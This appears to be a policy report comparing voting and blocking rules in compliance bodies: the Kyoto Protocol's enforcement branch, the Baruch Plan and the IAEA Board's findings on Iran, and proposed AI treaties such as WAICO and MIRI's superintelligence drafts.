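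Abstentions can concentrate this power further. If two Annex I members abstain and the other two split, the Annex I vote is tied, so a single opponent blocks a finding that has seven supporters. Still, with four members in the group, a finding can survive one dissenter, which would be impossible in the two-country council since proposed for AI.

### The cases

The enforcement branch decided eight matters in its first six years. The dates below come mainly from UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee* (2012). Those for Greece come from the Climate Litigation Database, and the restoration date for Bulgaria comes from Huggins (2015), in *The Desirability of Depoliticization*.

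| Country | Finding of noncompliance | Right to trade restored |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 17 April 2008 | 13 November 2008 |
| Canada | None (case closed June 2008) | Never lost |
| Croatia | 26 November 2009 | 8 February 2012 |
| Bulgaria | June 2010 | 4 February 2011 |
| Romania | 27 August 2011 | 13 July 2012 |
| Ukraine | 12 October 2011 | 9 March 2012 |
| Lithuania | 21 December 2011 | 24 October 2012 |
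| Slovakia | 17 August 2012 | Never lost |

UNFCCC lists four later cases, concerning Ukraine again, Monaco, Kazakhstan and Liechtenstein.

None of the first eight cases was about emissions above a target, which nobody could assess until the 2008–2012 period ended. Most concerned the national system, the offices and procedures a country uses to estimate its emissions. Canada's case was about its registry of emission units, which was not ready when the experts reviewed it. By June 2008 the registry was working, and the branch dropped the case.

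Findings had quick effects because they cost these countries money. A country that fails the conditions for trading cannot sell its spare emission allowances, and several of the former communist countries had plenty to sell because their heavy industry had collapsed after 1990. All five countries that lost their trading rights over a national system regained them within eleven months, with Greece taking seven. Lithuania asked for its rights back in June 2012, but the branch refused until another expert visit satisfied it three months later.

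Croatia disputed the experts' figures for more than two years. It had added 3.5 million tonnes to its base-year emissions, relying on an allowance governments had granted it under the parent Convention, and the larger base would have let it emit more under the Protocol. The branch held that the allowance did not carry over. Croatia appealed, later withdrew the appeal, and accepted the figures at the end of 2011.

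This was also the finding on which the members are known to have voted. They agreed by consensus in September 2009 to take up the case, and voted electronically on the final decision in November (UNFCCC, 2009). UNFCCC (2009) lists nine members in favour, none against and one abstaining, Oleg Shamanov of Russia. The other three Annex I members, from the Netherlands, Germany and Switzerland, all voted for the finding, though two of them together could have stopped it. Three of the nine supporters are not listed in the decision as having taken part in considering and drafting it, which is a weakness in a body that resembles a court.

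The branch relied on electronic votes partly because it had trouble getting enough members to its meetings. Eight of the ten members must be present for a decision, so three absences can prevent one, just as three opposing votes can block a finding. Four of the branch's six meetings between November 2011 and October 2012 fell short of eight members, and the secretariat had to collect the missing votes electronically, including for the preliminary finding against Lithuania. The committee blamed last-minute withdrawals. It asked the parties to pay every member's travel costs, which it considered essential to the members' independence, but the parties kept the existing practice.

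This record shows no sign of Annex I members shielding one another. But the accused were mostly small states, and several were among the poorer countries of the group. Much of this is because the breaches concerned statistics, and rich countries with well-staffed statistical offices rarely fail tests of their statistics. Huggins also found that the expert teams, who were supposed to review reports, had begun informally settling problems with governments, and that the facilitative branch was largely bypassed. Only matters the experts had failed to settle reached a vote, so a vote count cannot show what governments obtained from the experts earlier.

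### A deadlock without separate majorities

The facilitative branch has the same allocation of seats and three-quarters rule as the enforcement branch. Wiser's report applies the separate majorities to both branches, but the adopted text requires them only in the enforcement branch. The facilitative branch therefore gives some idea of how the three-quarters rule works without separate majorities, and the rule worked badly in the branch's first case.

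In May 2006 South Africa, on behalf of the G-77 and China, complained that Annex I countries had not submitted required reports on their progress. The secretariat sent the complaint to fifteen of them, including Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Russia. UNFCCC's *Report to the Compliance Committee on the deliberations in the facilitative branch* (2006) gives the votes of 21 June. A motion to proceed received four votes for and four against, with two abstentions, and a motion not to proceed split five to five. Neither motion won the required three-quarters majority, so the branch could neither hear the complaint nor dismiss it, and the fifteen countries faced no further action. The branch did vote to drop Latvia and Slovenia, whose reports had since arrived, by seven to one with two abstentions.

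Opponents objected to the complaint on procedural grounds, arguing that only a single government could bring a case, that the complaint did not name the accused countries individually, and that it offered no supporting information. Some of these objections were reasonable, so it is hard to explain the vote as mere solidarity. The published totals do not name the voters, but six members came from outside Annex I and only four members voted to proceed, so at least two of the six did not support a complaint brought on behalf of their own bloc (own calculation). The three-quarters rule was enough to protect the accused here, and separate majorities would have added no protection.

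### Leaving instead of blocking

Canada had accepted a target of 6 per cent below its base-year emissions for 2008 to 2012, but the projections before the facilitative branch showed its emissions at 21 per cent above the base-year level. Canada had told the experts that it did not plan to make significant use of carbon trading to close the gap.

In December 2011 Canada gave notice that it was leaving the Protocol. Its environment minister put the cost of buying enough allowances to comply at about C$14 billion. Withdrawal takes effect a year after notice, so Canada's took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the target period ended. The facilitative branch wrote to Canada in February 2012 to offer a dialogue about its likely breach. Canada's chief negotiator replied in April that his country would no longer be a party "when compliance would be assessed" and that there was little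 value in talking. In October the branch published the letters and closed the matter. Huggins quotes two members of the enforcement branch, René Lefeber and Sebastian Oberthür, on the "heavy criticism" the whole system attracted as a result.

If Canada had stayed in the Protocol, its case would have been a poor one for a blocking vote. It would have needed two of the four Annex I members, and Japan and Russia had been its negotiating partners, but members have to give reasons for their decisions. *The Treaty Compliance Challenge* (Gillenwater 2010) describes the final determination as simply a comparison of a country's emissions with its holdings of allowances, so two lawyers would have had to put their names to reasons for rejecting basic arithmetic. The separate majority helps an accused state most when the facts or the obligation are open to argument, as they were for Croatia.

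The penalty also posed little threat to Canada. A country over its target loses 1.3 tonnes from its next allocation for every tonne of excess. If Canada had taken on the same target for another five years, the deduction would have been severe, cutting its allowance from 94 to about 59 per cent of base-year emissions (own calculation). But the deduction required a next target, and Gillenwater pointed out in 2010 that nobody had negotiated one. Japan and Russia later stayed in the Protocol but declined a second target. The other sanction, a ban on selling allowances, is no threat to a country that has none to spare. Under the Protocol, consequences could be made legally binding only by amendment, and the parties gave up on the amendment in 2012.

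Canada left the treaty to avoid a finding that would have had little practical effect on it. Domestic politics had a lot to do with the decision, since the government of the day had never liked the treaty and the United States, Canada's main trading partner, had stayed out. Still, the episode suggests that a formal finding can matter to a government even without a working penalty, and that a strong state that cannot count on the vote can more easily withdraw. The separate majority did not keep Canada in the treaty or bring in the United States. We cannot know whether it persuaded Japan and Russia to ratify, though they asked for protection and ratified after getting it.

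The voting rule does not explain any case in which a large emitter avoided being found over its target in the first period. The one clear case is Canada, which avoided a finding by withdrawing. Allowing a simple majority to find a breach would not have changed this, because it would have given Canada more reason to leave.

Ukraine and Romania stayed in the Protocol and repaired their statistics because they could sell allowances only as members in good standing. Canada lost nothing it wanted by leaving, and it could go on emitting as before. A withdrawal clause can make leaving a little less attractive. Kyoto's one year of notice was far too short. The assessment of the 2008–2012 targets ran into late 2015, so on Canada's reasoning a country could have left as late as 2014. The treaty that set up the International Criminal Court is stricter, because withdrawal does not end the court's power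 over crimes committed while the state was a member. The Philippines left in 2019, and in March 2025 the court took custody of its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, over killings from the years of membership. His transfer required a later Philippine government willing to hand him over. A similar clause in the Protocol would have let the enforcement branch make its finding against Canada, but it would not have given the branch any more means of collecting the allowances.

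## Atomic energy: from the 1946 veto dispute to the IAEA Board

In 1946 governments argued over whether a state able to build a dangerous technology should be able to block a finding against itself. That January the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission made up of the eleven members of the Security Council and Canada. At its opening meeting on 14 June the American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority to own or manage all atomic activity that could threaten world security. He also proposed that no state should be able to veto punishment for breaking the rules.

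### Baruch's case and the Soviet reply

Under the UN Charter, each of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) could block action against any state, including itself. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch said in the speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the authority's plants.

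His main argument was that a long debate in the Council would use up the time available to respond. He thought another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but a state that seized one of the authority's plants could have one within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He asked to change the veto only in atomic matters.

Baruch's plan would also have made breaches easy to recognise. Only the authority could lawfully have run dangerous plants, so any such plant in other hands would have been a breach, whatever its owner intended. The finding would have rested on a plain fact, as it did when France changed its exchange rate in 1948. But Baruch did not say what majority should replace the veto, and the Soviet objection concerned that question.

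The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered within days with a counter-proposal, which Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, summarised in a telegram as a convention to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American plan. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) attributes the rejection to the new authority's use of majority voting, because the majority clearly belonged to the United States. Gromyko made a similar argument to the Security Council in March 1947, saying that the control agency would have majorities on whose goodwill the Soviet people could not count.

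The vote counts supported his argument. The Council then needed seven votes out of eleven, so a state without a veto would have needed four allies to block a decision (own calculation), and in 1946 the Soviet Union could rely only on Poland. On 30 December the Commission voted on its first report, which included the ban on vetoes. Ten members supported the report, none opposed it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, Kihss (1946) reported in the New York Herald Tribune.

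The only state with atomic bombs had thus offered to give up its veto, while a state still trying to build a bomb insisted on keeping its own. The entrenchment objection would imply the opposite pattern. Each government's position reflected how it expected the votes to fall, since a state that can rely on a friendly majority has little use for a veto. The plan's timetable also favoured the United States, which would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system and its punishments were working. Until then, other states would have had to accept controls on a weapon that the United States still possessed.

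The Commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the veto still applied. By 1948 the United States wanted to suspend the Commission's work. In the Security Council debate, Dmitry Manuilsky of Soviet Ukraine attacked the proposal but acknowledged that most of the Commission supported it. That June the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the majority's plan.

The plan may have failed for reasons other than its veto clause. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, an archive of Soviet documents, suggests that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the American report on which Baruch built, later wrote that the promise of swift and sure punishment added nothing to the treaty and was almost certain to put off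 the Russians. He had a point, because the other powers could have punished a large state for building a bomb only through war, and they would hardly have gone to war just because a majority had voted for it.

### How much power the veto gives

The Security Council has kept the veto, and governments still refer serious breaches of nuclear agreements to it. It now has fifteen members, ten of them elected for two-year terms. A substantive decision needs nine votes in favor and no vote against from a permanent member. The following figures are this report's own calculation and count an abstention as a vote against.

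| | Each permanent member | Each elected member | Five permanent members together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swings | 848 | 84 | 4,240 of 5,080 |
| Banzhaf index | 16.7% | 1.7% | 83.5% |
| Shapley-Shubik index | 19.6% | 0.2% | 98.1% |
| Power to prevent | 1 | 0.10 | – |
| Power to initiate | 0.027 | 0.003 | – |

A winning coalition needs all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones, so 848 of the 32,768 possible coalitions win. A permanent member has a swing in all 848. An elected member has a swing only in the 84 coalitions that consist of itself, the five permanent members and three other elected members.

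The two indices give different results for the elected members because the Shapley-Shubik index weights a swing by the size of the coalition. It counts a swing in the coalition of all fifteen 3,003 times as much as one in a coalition of nine, while the Banzhaf index counts them equally. Only permanent members have swings in the large coalitions.

When members declare their votes in sequence, an elected member casts the deciding vote only if all five permanent members are among the first eight to declare, which happens in 56 cases out of 3,003, or 1.9 per cent. In every other order, the last permanent member to declare decides. Shapley and Shubik made this calculation in 1954 for the original Council of eleven and gave the five permanent members 76/77 of the power, or 98.7 per cent. The enlargement of 1965, which added four elected seats, therefore reduced their share on this index only to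 98.1 per cent. On the Banzhaf index their share fell from 90.5 to 83.5 per cent (own calculation).

For a state facing a finding, the difference between 83 and 98 per cent matters much less than the power to prevent, which is 1 for a permanent member and 0.10 for an elected one. The calculation leaves out the long-standing practice that a permanent member's abstention does not block a decision, so a permanent member has to oppose a measure openly to stop it.

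The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Security Council votes recommending a peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force. A permanent member may therefore veto measures against itself. Russia did so in February 2022, when eleven members voted to condemn its invasion of Ukraine. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea, which thirteen members had voted to keep. The panel had been investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean arms.

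### Designated seats and equal votes

Governments approved the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in October 1956. Under Article XII.C, inspectors report a suspected breach, and the Agency's Board of Governors decides whether it amounts to noncompliance. If so, the Board must report it to the Security Council. The Soviet Union, which had feared hostile majorities in 1946, could accept a majority vote on the finding more easily because it kept its veto over the punishment.

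The Board has 35 members. The General Conference, made up of all member states, elects 22 of them, and the outgoing Board designates the other 13. Under the Statute, the designated seats go to the ten members most advanced in atomic technology, including the production of nuclear raw materials, and to the most advanced member in any of eight regions not represented among those ten. EEAS's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors* (2025), from the European Union's diplomatic service, describes the designated members simply as the countries "most advanced in nuclear technology".

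Every Board member has one vote, but a designated member has that vote every year. About 167 of the Agency's roughly 180 members share the 22 elected seats. Over time, a designated member therefore casts an average of seven or eight times as many votes as an ordinary member (own calculation). This works as a mild form of weighted voting without giving any state a veto.

The Statute has no formula for ranking members, and the Board has interpreted "most advanced" loosely. IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2024) lists Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list includes Germany, which closed its last power reactors in 2023, but not South Korea, which runs more than twenty. IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025) lists the Netherlands instead of Belgium,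 although neither country's nuclear industry had changed much. According to the IAEA (2025), the General Conference then elected Belgium to an ordinary seat, so Belgium kept its vote. Losing a designation has little effect under this system, but governments would fight much harder over the list if designated states had a collective veto.

Changing the size of the Board is already slow. In VCDNP's (2026) history of the Board, the chapter on the third expansion is titled "A Long and Tiresome Journey". In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment to enlarge the Board to 43 members, but too few governments have ratified it, and in September 2026 the Board still had 35 members.

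Most decisions, including findings of noncompliance, need a majority of the members "present and voting" (English text in Gesetzblatt der DDR, East Germany's law gazette, 1974). Under the usual UN practice, members that abstain do not count as voting. The Board's finding against Syria in June 2011 depended on this, because 17 members voted for it, 6 voted against, and 11 abstained. The supporters were half of the 34 members who took part and fewer than half of the Board. The Board may also decide, by a simple majority, to require a two-thirds majority for a further category of question.

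Capable states accepted this rule partly because it exposes the strongest of them to little risk. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), only states without nuclear weapons must put all their nuclear material under the Agency's inspection. The five nuclear powers the treaty recognises, which are also the Council's permanent members, have voluntarily opened some civil plants to inspectors. The Board has found Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran in noncompliance, and none of them held a designated seat. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium, and the Board expressed serious concern without making a finding. South Korea was friendly with most of the designated members, but the case is weak evidence of favouritism because the amount was tiny and South Korea had reported the experiments itself.

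### Would the designated members have found against Iran?

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in noncompliance with its NPT safeguards agreement, the treaty under which the Agency inspects Iran's nuclear material. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran had since 2019 repeatedly failed to explain nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reports 19 votes for, 3 against and 11 abstentions. Paraguay and Venezuela could not vote because they had not paid their contributions.

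The news report *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025) gives every member's position, so the votes can be sorted by group (own count) to see whether the resolution would have passed if the Statute had also required a majority of the designated members.

| Group | For | Against | Abstaining | Majority of votes cast? | Majority if abstentions count as votes against? |
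|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 33 members able to vote | 19 | 3 | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| 13 designated members | 8 | 2 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 elected members able to vote | 11 | 1 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 nuclear-armed states on the Board | 3 | 2 | 2 | Yes | No |

The finding against Iran had a majority of the designated members under either way of counting. Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States voted for it, Russia and China voted against, and Brazil, India and South Africa abstained. Among the elected members, 11 supported the finding, which is a majority of the 20 who could vote but only half of all 22. Paraguay and Venezuela could not vote because they had unpaid dues. If the rule had required a majority of each group's full membership, the finding would have failed.

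Abstentions become decisive if the drafters raise the threshold or narrow the group. Under a two-thirds rule among the designated members, the finding would pass with eight of the ten votes cast, but it would fail if abstentions counted towards the total, because eight of thirteen members is less than two-thirds. If the capable states were those with nuclear weapons, the group on the Board would be the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia, China, India and Pakistan. Under a simple majority, the finding would then pass by three votes to two if abstentions were ignored, or fail with three supporters out of seven if they counted. A treaty that requires a concurrent majority of capable states therefore needs a precise rule on abstentions.

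A majority requirement for designated members would also protect some states much more than others. If the accused had been a friend of the eight designated members that voted for the finding, those eight could have blocked it even if the other 25 members able to vote had all supported it. Russia, China and the three abstaining members together could not have blocked a finding, since blocking would take seven of the thirteen designated members (own calculation). Governments would not divide the same way in every case, but whoever designates the capable states largely decides which of them the rule protects. On this Board, that would have been the group that already had a majority.

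### From the finding to the Security Council

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the night after the finding, and the United States joined later that month. Iran suspended its cooperation with the Agency. The Board had postponed its required report to the Security Council. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, the Board could have reported in September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026 but did not. The four governments call the report mandatory, yet the Board took almost fifteen months to make it.

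| Date | For | Against | Abstaining | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | First finding against Iran |
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | New finding |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Call for full compliance and information on enriched uranium |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Reminder of the 2025 finding |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Report to the Security Council |

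The figures come from IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005), AFP, Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) and Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* dates the finding to June 2026, but that month's resolution only recalls the finding made a year earlier. Russia and China voted against all four recent resolutions. Burkina Faso joined them in June 2025, and Niger did so in at least two of the other three votes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in September 2026 one member again lost its vote because it was in arrears.

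The September resolution also had broad support among the designated members. Eight of the thirteen sponsored it, so if they all voted for it, it had a majority of the group however one counts abstentions (own count).

The accused state and the voting rule were the same in both Iranian cases. In 2005 Russia and China abstained on the finding, and in February 2006 they voted with the majority to report Iran to the Security Council. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it did not. In September 2026 Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the new report "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical matter. The Arms Control Association and The Philadelphia Inquirer both think new Council action is unlikely because Russia and China can veto it. Between the two cases, their relations with the West had changed far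 more than the procedure had. The facts were also harder to judge in 2026, since Iran argued that the American and Israeli attacks had made safe access to the bombed plants impossible.

Some UN sanctions on Iran had already returned under a procedure negotiated as part of the 2015 nuclear deal. Under the Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal, any participating government could declare Iran in serious breach, and the old sanctions would come back after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions, while France, the United Kingdom and the United States could each veto a resolution to prevent it. The United Kingdom, France and Germany made the declaration in August 2025. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, five short of the nine needed, so the sanctions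 returned at the end of the month without a veto. Russia and China have refused to recognise the sanctions, and the Council has no way of making them do so.

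## Voting rules in AI agreements and drafts, 2025-2026

Unlike the IAEA's safeguards, an AI agreement would have to bind its strongest members from the start. Four texts written since 2025 contain voting rules that might apply to the United States or China. Governments have signed only one, the agreement that created the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026. The other three are proposals by researchers, who were free to choose any rule. Two of the proposals would let the United States block a finding against itself.

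### WAICO: equal votes and little to enforce

Every member of WAICO has one vote on its Council. According to Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, Article 7 of the agreement requires at least two-thirds of the members to attend and the Council to seek consensus first. If it cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting.

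Representatives of 29 countries signed on 16 July. Magliveras calculates that if all 29 became members, any 13 could carry a decision. With only the quorum of 20 present, a decision would normally need 14 votes, because two-thirds of 20 is 13.3. Thirteen would be enough only if someone present abstained (own calculation). By 12 August there were 38 founding states, according to Anna Sytnik's (Сытник) commentary *Интеллектуальное большинство* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. If all 38 voted, China could block a decision with twelve allies. With only the quorum of 26 present, it would need eight (own calculation).

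But the agreement gives the Council almost nothing to make findings about. WAICO has two permanent organs, the Council and a Secretariat, and no inspectors. It covers only civilian AI. Its purposes are to spread access to AI, align national strategies and standards, and address risks together. None of these sets a limit that a member could exceed. Sytnik notes that members settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration, and that the agreement provides no standing body of independent scientists. The clearest duty a member could breach is to pay its annual contribution. The United States is not a member, so it does not have that duty. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out that no G7 or EU country joined.

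The founders justified the organisation by the needs of less capable states. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the same conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Equal votes suit that aim, but China has a good deal of what Zamora's source called invisible weighting. It hosts the headquarters and keeps the treaty documents. It has also promised 5,000 training places to developing countries and a weather-warning system to 30 of them. Sytnik adds that the agreement does not cap the share of the budget that one donor may provide. A government that relied on this help would think carefully before voting against China, even with an equal vote.

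The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China was the first to ratify, its foreign ministry's spokesman said in La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. The Russian government has accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 as the agreement's effective date, but elsewhere links that date to the Russian government's resolution.

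Magliveras worries that if the organisation had only three members, two would make a quorum and one could decide. One member could decide only if the other abstained, because a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both. Still, he is right that three members would be a strange start for a world body.

WAICO could acquire a compliance role later. The Council may set up subsidiary bodies, and Magliveras thinks it could adopt binding principles without a new treaty. If it did both, the ordinary two-thirds rule would presumably govern findings, and China would have no veto. Nothing suggests that members want this yet. At the organisation's first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and called for affordable access to computing power, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, but neither proposal concerned compliance.

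### One treaty text under two voting rules

Two of the researchers' drafts come from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a version that MIRI's technical governance team published in November 2025. Long passages of the two are identical, but they give the decision to different states, so comparing them shows what the voting rule alone would change.

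Both drafts aim to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Any group of chips with more combined capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 processors would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Both drafts also presume that unauthorised development beyond the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove intent. As in Baruch's 1946 plan, most breaches would be plain matters of fact once found.

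Articles X to XII deal with finding violations. A party that suspects another of a violation notifies it, and the accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the accuser is not satisfied with the explanation, it can ask the Executive Council to adjudicate and to order a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host country must grant access within 24 hours. If the Council determines that there was a violation, it may require more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres.

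In the book's draft, the Executive Council has 15 members with one vote each. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold permanent seats, and regions share the other ten, which have two-year terms. A majority can order a challenge inspection or make a finding. This arrangement resembles the Security Council without the veto, which is close to what Baruch wanted and Gromyko refused. Every member's power to prevent and power to initiate would both be 0.21. A permanent member of the Security Council has a power to prevent of 1 and a power to initiate of about 0.03. If all 15 members voted, the United States or China would need seven allies to block a finding (own calculations).

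It would be easier to block a finding by staying away. The quorum is ten, so an accused state and five friendly states could prevent a vote by their absence (own calculation). The draft is also unclear about whether a majority means a majority of all members or only of those voting. Its clause on technical changes counts members "present and voting", while the clauses on inspections and other decisions say only that they need a majority. If ten members were present and all voted, a finding would take six votes under a majority of those voting and eight under a majority of all members. The same difference decided the IAEA's vote on Syria.

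The draft bases its permanent Council seats on the settlement of 1945, not on the ability to build AI. Britain, France and Russia would hold permanent seats, while Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, all essential to making advanced chips, would have to win election. The draft gives AI-capable states no extra votes. Its main principle, that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every party, is a reason to bind those states but not to give them more votes.

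Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. All its "proactive" decisions need consensus, and the draft expressly applies that rule to challenge inspections. It does not specify whether a finding of noncompliance is proactive, but such a finding is hard to read as anything else. Each country could therefore block a challenge inspection of itself and, on this reading, a finding that it had broken the treaty. Each could also veto the decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the staff who track chips and monitor training.

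The United States and China could together find any other party in breach. The Council may invite other governments to its discussions, but they cannot vote. In Coleman's terms, the United States and China would each have a power to prevent of 1 and a power to initiate of one third, and every other party would have zero for both (own calculation). No rule in the IMF, the European Union or the coffee organisation concentrates voting power nearly this much.

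Scher and colleagues defend it by arguing that decision-making power "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities". The United States and China do most of the world's frontier AI development, so any agreement needs both of them. The agreement would adapt more slowly to a fast-moving technology if more parties had to approve each change. Other strong states would join only if it suited their interests, and the draft leaves them to negotiate for seats. Scher and colleagues also think that requiring consensus makes the limits harder to relax under short-term pressure.

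That last argument holds for the limits, because a cap on training stays in place if members cannot agree to raise it. But the same rule protects a member that appears to be cheating.

#### Permission instead of accusation

Scher and colleagues use the same logic to better effect in Article IV. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Here the two vetoes work against the state that wants to train a model, since either country could stop the other's run without accusing it of anything.

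The book's draft has the opposite default. A country reports the run to the new agency, and the run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period as often as it likes. An equal vote among 15 states would thus make it easier to condemn a capable state after the fact, while the two-country rule would make it easier to stop one beforehand. For runs that countries declare, the two-country rule is probably worth more, since it does not require a majority against a great power.

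For undeclared runs, however, an American suspicion about a hidden Chinese data centre could lead to a challenge inspection only if China agreed. The book's draft would require eight votes for an inspection. Under both drafts, the accused state and the accuser must also each approve the inspectors. This is a smaller obstacle, and lists agreed in advance should limit the delay.

In a council of two, barring the accused from voting, as the European Union does in its deficit cases, would leave the accuser as sole judge. No sensible government would accept a verdict by its chief rival, but the only alternative is to give the accused a veto.

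Enlarging the Council would solve the problem only if the drafters also gave up consensus. Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states may join the Council. Under the present rule, each new member would gain a veto it could use to protect itself and its allies. With five members, each member's power to initiate would fall from 1/3 to 1/31 (own calculation). A larger Council that kept the consensus rule would look more legitimate but find fewer breaches.

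#### Protective Actions without a finding

Under Article XII of both drafts, any party with "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence may take Protective Actions without a prior finding of noncompliance. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies, the party should first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The party must publish a statement of its aims and stop once the threat has ended. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

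The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and can treat misuse as a violation. In the book's draft, eight members could condemn an American strike on a Chinese data centre. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States could block the condemnation, and China could have blocked the inspection that might have shown the strike to be unnecessary. The two drafts use nearly the same wording on this point, and the outcomes differ entirely because of who votes.

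Scher and colleagues hope their short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before acting. But in a dispute between the two Council members, there would be no ruling unless the accused consented. They acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires, and say they made that power explicit because deterrence is central to the plan. Still, a finding can slow events down by making the accuser show its evidence to governments that have less at stake and by giving a hesitant leader a reason to wait.

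Arms control between the superpowers has managed without such a step. Scher and colleagues cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which left each side to verify the other's compliance. The treaty's first 25 years or so are encouraging. But in 2014 the United States accused Russia of a violation, Russia denied it, and no outside body could settle the question. The United States withdrew in 2019. Missiles of that range changed little during the five-year dispute, but a state that suspected a secret superintelligence project would not feel that it could wait that long.

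The amendment and withdrawal clauses also affect how much a finding would matter. Under Article XIV of the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China can amend the whole agreement by themselves, so they could lift a limit they both found inconvenient without breaching the agreement. The book's draft requires every party to accept an amendment or not reject it within 90 days. Under both drafts, a departing state must give twelve months' notice and remove its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable, and it would remain exposed to Protective Actions. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol on much easier terms, though it is difficult to imagine inspectors under either draft taking the chips of a departing United States.

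### Votes by equity

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that several governments build advanced AI together and ban frontier training elsewhere, rather than stop the capable states from building it. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong, but its gaps are still instructive because a real negotiation would have to fill them.

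The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would follow equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders a combined 15 per cent. The plan reserves 10 per cent for countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. Later investors, possibly including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, but companies would get no votes.

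Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States would make them alone, and no other member's vote could change the result, whatever that member had paid. The note gives two versions of the rule for major decisions. The version in the main text requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Its examples of major decisions are the goals the AI should follow, when to deploy it, and when to release a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system). It does not mention findings of breach.

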